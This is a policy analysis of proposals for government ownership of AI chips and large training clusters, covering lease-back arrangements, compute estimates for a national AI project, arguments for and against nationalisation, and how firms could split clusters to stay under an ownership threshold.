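### Old chips and new production

AI chips soon become obsolete, unlike the gold that the government took in 1933. The stock of chips also grows so fast that most of it is always new. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the last two years' shipments would make up a large majority of the total even if chips lasted forever. If the stock tripled every year, a government that took all existing chips and no later ones would own a third of the world's compute after one year and a ninth after two. If the stock only doubled, the government's share would be half and then a quarter.

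If the total number of chips tripled each year, a government that controlled only new chips would control two-thirds of the total after one year and eight-ninths after two. To take title to the new chips, it would have to buy them, and Nvidia's alone cost more than $100 billion a quarter. If it only licensed or allocated them, it could leave the buyers to pay.

The United States is well placed to do this because American companies design nearly all the chips. In Voronoi's count for late 2025, chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon made up 97% of the compute, and chips from the Chinese company Huawei made up the rest. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

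Existing chips would still matter in two situations. The first is if chip production slows. Epoch AI doubts that spending can keep growing at its recent pace unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth, and if sales levelled off, old chips would remain a large part of the total for years. The second is if today's chips are already enough to create a danger. Epoch AI calculates that the equivalent of a million H100s could handle dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A government that considered the next training run too dangerous could not wait two years for the existing stock to become unimportant, but it could order the owners to stop much sooner than it could value and buy their chips.

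### Hospitals, banks and cloud customers under a lease

If Congress took title to every advanced AI chip in the country and leased each one back to its former owner, a hospital that rents computing from Microsoft might notice nothing on the first day. The hospital never owned the chips, its contract would still be with Microsoft, and the same engineers would run the same machines.

The hospital would depend on Congress to protect that contract. In 1917 the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output of plate for the following year. Omnia Commercial, which had a contract to buy plate from the company at a good price, lost its expected profit. The Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that the government owed Omnia nothing, because it had taken the steel and not the contract. If a federal lease required Microsoft to give the military priority, the hospital might also be owed nothing for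 the computing time it lost.

A bank with its own machines would deal with the government directly. Suppose it bought 1,000 chips two years ago for $30 million, and they are now worth $18 million. The government buys them for that amount and leases them back to the bank for their last three years. To recover its $18 million with 4.5% interest, the government has to charge about $6.5 million a year, or $19.6 million in all.

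For the bank, this is much like taking out a three-year loan secured by the chips. The government would recover most of the huge cost of compensation as rent, provided lessees kept paying. If demand for AI collapsed and the bank could end its lease early, it would keep the $18 million and return the chips, and taxpayers would bear the loss. A lease that the bank could not end would protect taxpayers better, but the bank would have to keep paying for chips it no longer wanted and did not own.

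Local governments could lose money too. Some counties with many data centres rely heavily on taxing the computer equipment inside, and states and local governments cannot tax federal property directly. They would have to tax the companies that lease it, or ask Congress for payments like those the Atomic Energy Commission made to towns near its plants.

The Commission could recall uranium from a laboratory that misused it, which would stop the laboratory's experiment. If the government recalled chips from a cloud company that had broken the rules, it might shut down a hospital's patient records or a bank's fraud checks, although neither had done anything wrong. The terms of the lease would therefore have to give such customers time to move, or let officials replace the operator while the machines kept running.

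Customers would also want to know what data the government could see. Title to a chip does not give the government a right to read the data on it, but a lease could require the operator to keep records of what customers run. Foreign companies might move their data elsewhere even if the lease promised them privacy.

The government would also have to decide whose lease to renew. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that under nationalisation officials would choose which companies and technical approaches to support, and that innovation would suffer. This danger would be small if every former owner could renew automatically on the same terms, but the government would then gain little from holding title, since it could have attached those terms to a licence.

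After three years, the bank in the example would need new chips. If Congress had claimed only the chips that existed when the law passed, the bank could buy its replacements from Nvidia and own them outright.

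## Proposals for the state to own only the largest training clusters

A government that wanted control over the most capable AI systems could take only the clusters large enough to train them, and run those clusters itself or through contractors. It could leave smaller holdings, such as a bank's thousand chips, in private hands, much as Congress let universities keep small research reactors in 1946. Several writers have proposed something like this, but few say how large a cluster would have to be for the state to own it.

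### Who would own what

The AI strategist Charles Jennings has made the proposal closest to the 1946 Act. According to *What AI nationalization could really look like*, he argued in 2023 that the United States needed "to nationalize key parts of AI" under a new Humane AI Commission. He took the Atomic Energy Commission as his model. Under this model, OODA Loop explains, the federal government would own AI infrastructure and private companies would operate it. The "key parts" might be the biggest clusters, but the phrase sets no cutoff.

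Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects a looser arrangement. In "The Project", chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will have some kind of project to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily and form a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the project would build a trillion-dollar cluster. The government would keep the military uses, and companies could sell civilian products once the immediate danger had passed.

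Aschenbrenner leaves open who would hold title to the cluster. He compares the companies' role to that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin, but concedes that this much private involvement would be unusual for a weapon of mass destruction, since firms that make parts for nuclear weapons never possess a finished one.

Congress's advisory commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" AI programme in 2024. Cowan reports in *The Soldier's Servant* that the commission asked for long-term contracts, money for leading AI and cloud companies, and the top defence priority rating, DX. The government could pay for clusters through such a programme without owning any.

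*The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, 2024) proposes that the government own data centres and develop its own models. Private companies could still own clusters of any size, under rules like those for public utilities. Sitaraman and Pascal also want civil servants to do the work, because they blame contracting for high costs and failures such as the botched launch of the government's health insurance website.

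Glenn Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, replies that the Department of Energy already works successfully with contractors. A private company, UT-Battelle, runs its Oak Ridge laboratory, and firms such as IBM build its supercomputers. Daniel Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, thinks the comparison between AI and the Manhattan Project soon fails, but he too sees a use for the project's surviving institutions.

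Newer proposals are about companies. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose turning the two firms into public agencies if investors abandon them. Something like a national laboratory would take over the firms' research, and local or regional utilities would run the computing. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also starts from a possible crash, which it says the government would have to deal with. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants to nationalize them without waiting for a crash. When readers took his column for a call to bail out the companies, he corrected them in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026).

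Plans to take over the AI labs would miss most of the big clusters, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. A government that took over both companies would get their models, staff and leases, but Microsoft, Amazon and other cloud companies would still own the hardware. Schneier and Sanders's proposal to hand the labs' computing to local utilities would therefore require the government to buy that hardware as well.

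In the strictest of these proposals, published in 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis called for a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people.) Member states would jointly support the consortium and ban everyone else from such work. The Acheson–Lilienthal report similarly proposed that one international authority run all plutonium plants.

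| Proposal | What becomes public | Where the line falls | Who operates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jennings | AI infrastructure | "Key parts of AI" | Private companies |
| Aschenbrenner | A share in a joint project | The leading effort to build superintelligence | Labs, cloud companies and government |
| Sitaraman and Pascal | New public data centres and models | None | Civil servants |
| Schneier and Sanders | OpenAI and Anthropic | Two named companies, if markets fail them | Public agencies and utilities |
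| Multinational AGI Consortium | All advanced AI development | Advanced AI | An international body |

### Plans that leave the clusters in private hands

Of the ownership proposals, government shares in AI companies have come closest to happening. In June 2026 President Trump said that "pieces" of the companies could go to the American public. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been privately suggesting government ownership since early 2025. OpenAI then offered the government 5% of the company, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation, according to press reports quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026). CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* says that Anthropic had held no talks about a government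 stake as of July. Trump later said "I might" when asked whether he would invest in the two companies.

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-off 50% tax on the big AI companies, payable in stock. A shareholder with half the votes could influence what a company trains, while one with 5% would have little say unless the deal gave it special rights. Neither would own the chips that the company rents.

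Critics also doubt that the public would gain much money. Techdirt asks who would bear the loss if the shares fell, and Fortune (2026) calls a stake in companies that burn tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer". Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* says a small public stake could serve as political insurance for the companies.

Public research computing does not require the state to take private property. The National AI Research Resource is a federal pilot programme that gives academics access to computing, but Sitaraman and Pascal consider it too small and not truly public. The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission brings the department's 17 national laboratories together with companies. According to Banyan Hill's *Who's Going to Pay for the AI Boom?*, the companies have committed more than $800 million in computing, models and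 other support, which is 8% of the cost of the first data centre at Piketon. Switzerland has gone further by building a public language model, Apertus. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* presents Apertus as a public option that private companies would have to match, and expressly not as a seizure of corporate AI.

Monitoring treaties regulate clusters without changing who owns them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft of one in November 2025. It would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips to be in a declared, monitored facility, and would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Running at 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would take five years to reach that limit.

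MIRI can set its threshold as low as 16 chips because monitoring a small cluster costs far less than buying it. A government that took ownership of every cluster above that size would be taking machines from thousands of universities, hospitals and small firms, which a plan limited to the largest clusters is supposed to avoid.

### How much compute one project could gather

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimated what the United States could do by the end of 2027 if private companies pooled their compute in a government project. They assumed that spending would reach the same share of national output as either the Manhattan Project (0.4%, or about $122 billion a year) or the Apollo programme (0.8%, or about $244 billion) at their peaks.

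They projected Nvidia's American sales forward and arrived at a national stock equivalent to 27 million H100s. If all of these spent 100 days (8.64 million seconds) on one training run, using 8-bit numbers at 40% of top speed, they would perform

27,000,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁹ operations.

Berg and Ho's own figure for these chips is higher, about 3 × 10²⁹. Using a second method, based on what $244 billion a year would buy, they got 1.2 × 10²⁹. Their overall estimate is 2 × 10²⁹, about 500 times the largest training run known at the time.

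The chips have arrived sooner than Berg and Ho expected. Epoch AI's later count of 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025 implies about 15 million in the United States. If the stock tripled again in 2026, the American total passed 27 million around the middle of the year, about 18 months early. Epoch's count is not quite comparable with theirs, because it includes chips they left out, such as Google's, and chips that were not yet running. But spending has also exceeded their assumption. At the rate of the October quarter, Nvidia sells $430 billion of data-centre equipment a year. If three-quarters of that goes to the United States, it equals 1% of American output, a larger share than Apollo took, even though the government has not started a project.

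Their estimate that the 27 million chips would need 7.4 gigawatts looks too low. At the power consumption they give for an H100 server, plus 10% for cooling and other losses, the chips would need 38 gigawatts, or roughly half that with the more efficient chips they assume. They must also have multiplied by 40%, the share of top speed that the chips achieve, to get 7.4. But a chip running at 40% of its theoretical speed still draws most of its full power, so 15 to 19 gigawatts is more realistic. That is up to twice the planned capacity of the Portsmouth campus, and the project would almost certainly have to spread the run over several sites.

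A run of this size would also use every advanced chip in the country, so AI services that depend on American data centres would stop for more than three months. Berg and Ho do not recommend such a project. They estimate, more modestly, that pooling resources would give the largest developer four to five times as much compute as it would otherwise have. The government might not have to own anything to achieve this. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, the policy analyst Dean Ball concedes that the government could in principle commandeer compute through the Defense Production Act's priority orders.

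### What supporters expect from public ownership

Aschenbrenner's main argument is about security. A spy who copies a model's weights has stolen the whole product, and Aschenbrenner doubts that any company can stop a determined foreign government without the intelligence agencies' help. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. Outsiders can't check this, but the danger is plausible, and a few large sites are easier to guard than dozens.

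Guards and background checks don't require state ownership, though. Defence contractors keep military secrets in their own buildings under government rules, and Aschenbrenner himself cites Boeing as an example. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* proposes giving private companies clearance to do the riskiest research. Security at the training cluster also protects the model only while its weights stay there. Once a company copies them to other data centres to serve customers, a thief can try to steal them from any of those sites.

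Public ownership would also settle who controls the most powerful systems. Aschenbrenner thinks that no chief executive should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. At present the companies insist on that control. According to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships said that its contracts would not oblige it to give the Defense Department AGI. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that disputes like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon make nationalisation plausible, since both sides claim the right to set limits on use. In that dispute, however, the company wanted the stricter limits, and if the government had owned Claude, it could have used the model for surveillance without Anthropic's consent.

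The third argument is that companies racing each other will neglect safety. A merged project could delay a training run for three months, while a single company that did so might lose its customers. Schneier and Sanders add that public labs would avoid the expense of training several similar models at once. The safety argument is a good one for some form of coordination. A merger would end the race among American firms at the frontier, but not the race with China, which many supporters of a national project want to win.

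### What opponents fear

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make the best-known case against an AI Manhattan Project in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect that China would try to stop the United States from building a technology that could secure lasting American dominance. A government cluster of this size would be impossible to hide, and China could respond with espionage, cyberattacks or a physical attack on the data centre, so the project would make the United States less safe.

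One reply is that China would fear the superintelligence whoever owned the cluster. A private company close to building it would be just as tempting a target, and probably less well defended. The objection therefore applies much more to a government race to superintelligence than to public ownership. A government could own the largest clusters in order to slow development, although it might struggle to convince Beijing of this. Aschenbrenner, who wants to win the race, would offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own projects.

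Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute worries more about how the American government would use the power. He points out that the Trump administration used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. If the government owned AI systems, he argues, it could use similar pressure to influence their output.

Aschenbrenner responds that the government already controls weapons that could kill almost everyone in the country. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders keep that power in check, and few people think it would help to give companies their own warheads. But AI, unlike a warhead, is good at reading citizens' messages and changing their opinions, so these checks might not be enough. Limiting state ownership to the largest clusters would help, because people who distrusted the government's system could still use smaller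 private models, though the government would keep the most powerful one.

Thierer also expects progress to slow. He quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who observed that regulators come to identify the public interest with the companies they supervise. President Jimmy Carter later put Kahn in charge of the agency that set airline routes and fares, and Kahn concluded that it had to be abolished. James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform uses the Atomic Energy Commission as a warning, arguing in The Hill's *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation* that the Commission prioritized bombs over electricity.

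Erwin is right about the Commission's priorities, but the record does not show that private companies would have built reactors sooner. In 1946 they had neither the fuel nor the classified information they needed, and the Commission later leased them uranium on generous terms. AI already has a private industry, so public ownership could do more damage there. Opponents of a fast race may reply that they want slower progress at the frontier.

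Companies might also move abroad. Lockwood, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, asks what would keep AI development from moving to democratic countries with lighter rules, and suggests that some already look more stable than the United States. The American government can partly prevent this by refusing export licences for the chips that a foreign cluster would need, but it would have to refuse them to allies as well as rivals.

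Private investors would have little reason to finance a cluster that the government was going to take, so Congress would have to pay for the next one. Banyan Hill cites estimates of at least $500 billion for a campus on the scale of the one at Portsmouth, or about two years of spending at Apollo's peak share of GDP. AI companies would probably fight in court too. Fortune (2026) reports that private utilities repeatedly sued the Tennessee Valley Authority in the 1930s and built "spite lines" to keep public power out of their territory. The Authority survived, but it mostly brought electricity to places the utilities had neglected, whereas the largest AI clusters are the assets their owners value most.

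### Where to draw the line

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, compares AI with electricity, aerospace and the internet. A commenter on that essay objects that those industries had no single hard step for a government to control, and says the giant cluster is such a step for AI, as enrichment is for nuclear weapons. This analogy with enrichment holds only if developers need a giant cluster.

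The table shows what three possible thresholds for state ownership would mean for a cluster of H100s running for 100 days at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed. Newer chips would need less power for the same work.

| Line (H100s) | Power needed | Operations in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 42 MW | 10²⁶ |
| 300,000 | 420 MW | 10²⁷ |
| 3,000,000 | 4,200 MW | 10²⁸ |

The lowest threshold would include many ordinary cloud data centres. The highest would exempt every cluster OpenAI or Anthropic used in 2025, since neither company had 3 million H100 equivalents in total. The middle threshold is the most plausible for a law aimed at a few dozen sites, and it would cover the first data centre planned for Piketon.

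### A firm that splits its cluster

If Congress took title to every cluster of 300,000 H100s or more, a company that wanted 1.2 million could keep them all private by building five data centres in different states with 240,000 chips each.

The company can still train one model across all the sites. Each site holds a copy of the model and works on different data, and the sites regularly combine their adjustments to the weights. If the model has 2 trillion weights and the adjustment to each one takes 2 bytes, a site has to send 4 terabytes each time, which takes 16 seconds over a connection that carries 250 gigabytes a second.

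In ordinary training, the chips combine their results after every step. If a step takes 10 seconds, the sites would spend 16 of every 26 seconds waiting, and the split would waste most of the company's money. But if each site completes 100 steps before it sends anything, it waits only 16 seconds in every 1,016, or 1.6% of the time. Less frequent exchanges can make the training less effective. Even if that costs another 10%, the company gets the benefit of

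1,200,000 × 0.984 × 0.9 ≈ 1,063,000 chips,

more than three times the legal limit.

The numbers in this example are invented, but Google has already trained models using such methods. It trained its first Gemini model across several data centres in 2023. The same year, Google DeepMind researchers trained small language models with 500 times less communication than usual and almost no loss in quality. Developers may find this harder with the largest models.

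Congress could count linked sites as one cluster, as the export rule of November 2026 does for rented computing. The company's five sites would then exceed the limit together. The company could avoid this by dividing them among five companies that have different shareholders but are linked by a research agreement. Inspectors would have to notice that the five were training the same model, which would be hard to detect from their traffic. Four terabytes every 17 minutes averages about 31 gigabits a second, which a busy cloud data centre could send to its customers on a normal day.

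Companies would try harder to stay below a threshold for state ownership than one for licensing. Crossing the ownership threshold would mean losing the cluster, even if with compensation, rather than just filling in forms and accepting inspections. Many companies would stop just under the limit, at 299,000 chips, as reactor designers did at 19.75% enrichment.

### Time, better algorithms and running models

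The company could also train for longer. One of its sites, with 240,000 chips, would perform 10²⁷ operations in 125 days, compared with 100 days for a cluster at the limit. Delaying training by 25 days hardly justifies the cost of nationalising the industry's largest machines.

Better algorithms would further weaken the size threshold for state ownership, as they weaken any fixed limit on computing. Congress would have to keep lowering the threshold and buying clusters it had promised to leave in private hands.

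A size threshold would also cover data centres that do no training. A site with 400,000 chips might be used only to answer customers' questions. Congress could exempt such sites, but their owners could switch them to training within hours, so inspectors would have to monitor what the chips were running.

Even the difference between training and running a model is becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, which now makes up a large part of training, the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the successful ones. Producing the attempts involves the same computation as answering customers, and it can be spread across dozens of separate data centres that need only send back text and scores and receive updated weights from time to time. A developer could therefore keep the part that needs closely connected chips in one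 cluster below the size threshold for state ownership, and do the rest wherever it had spare capacity.
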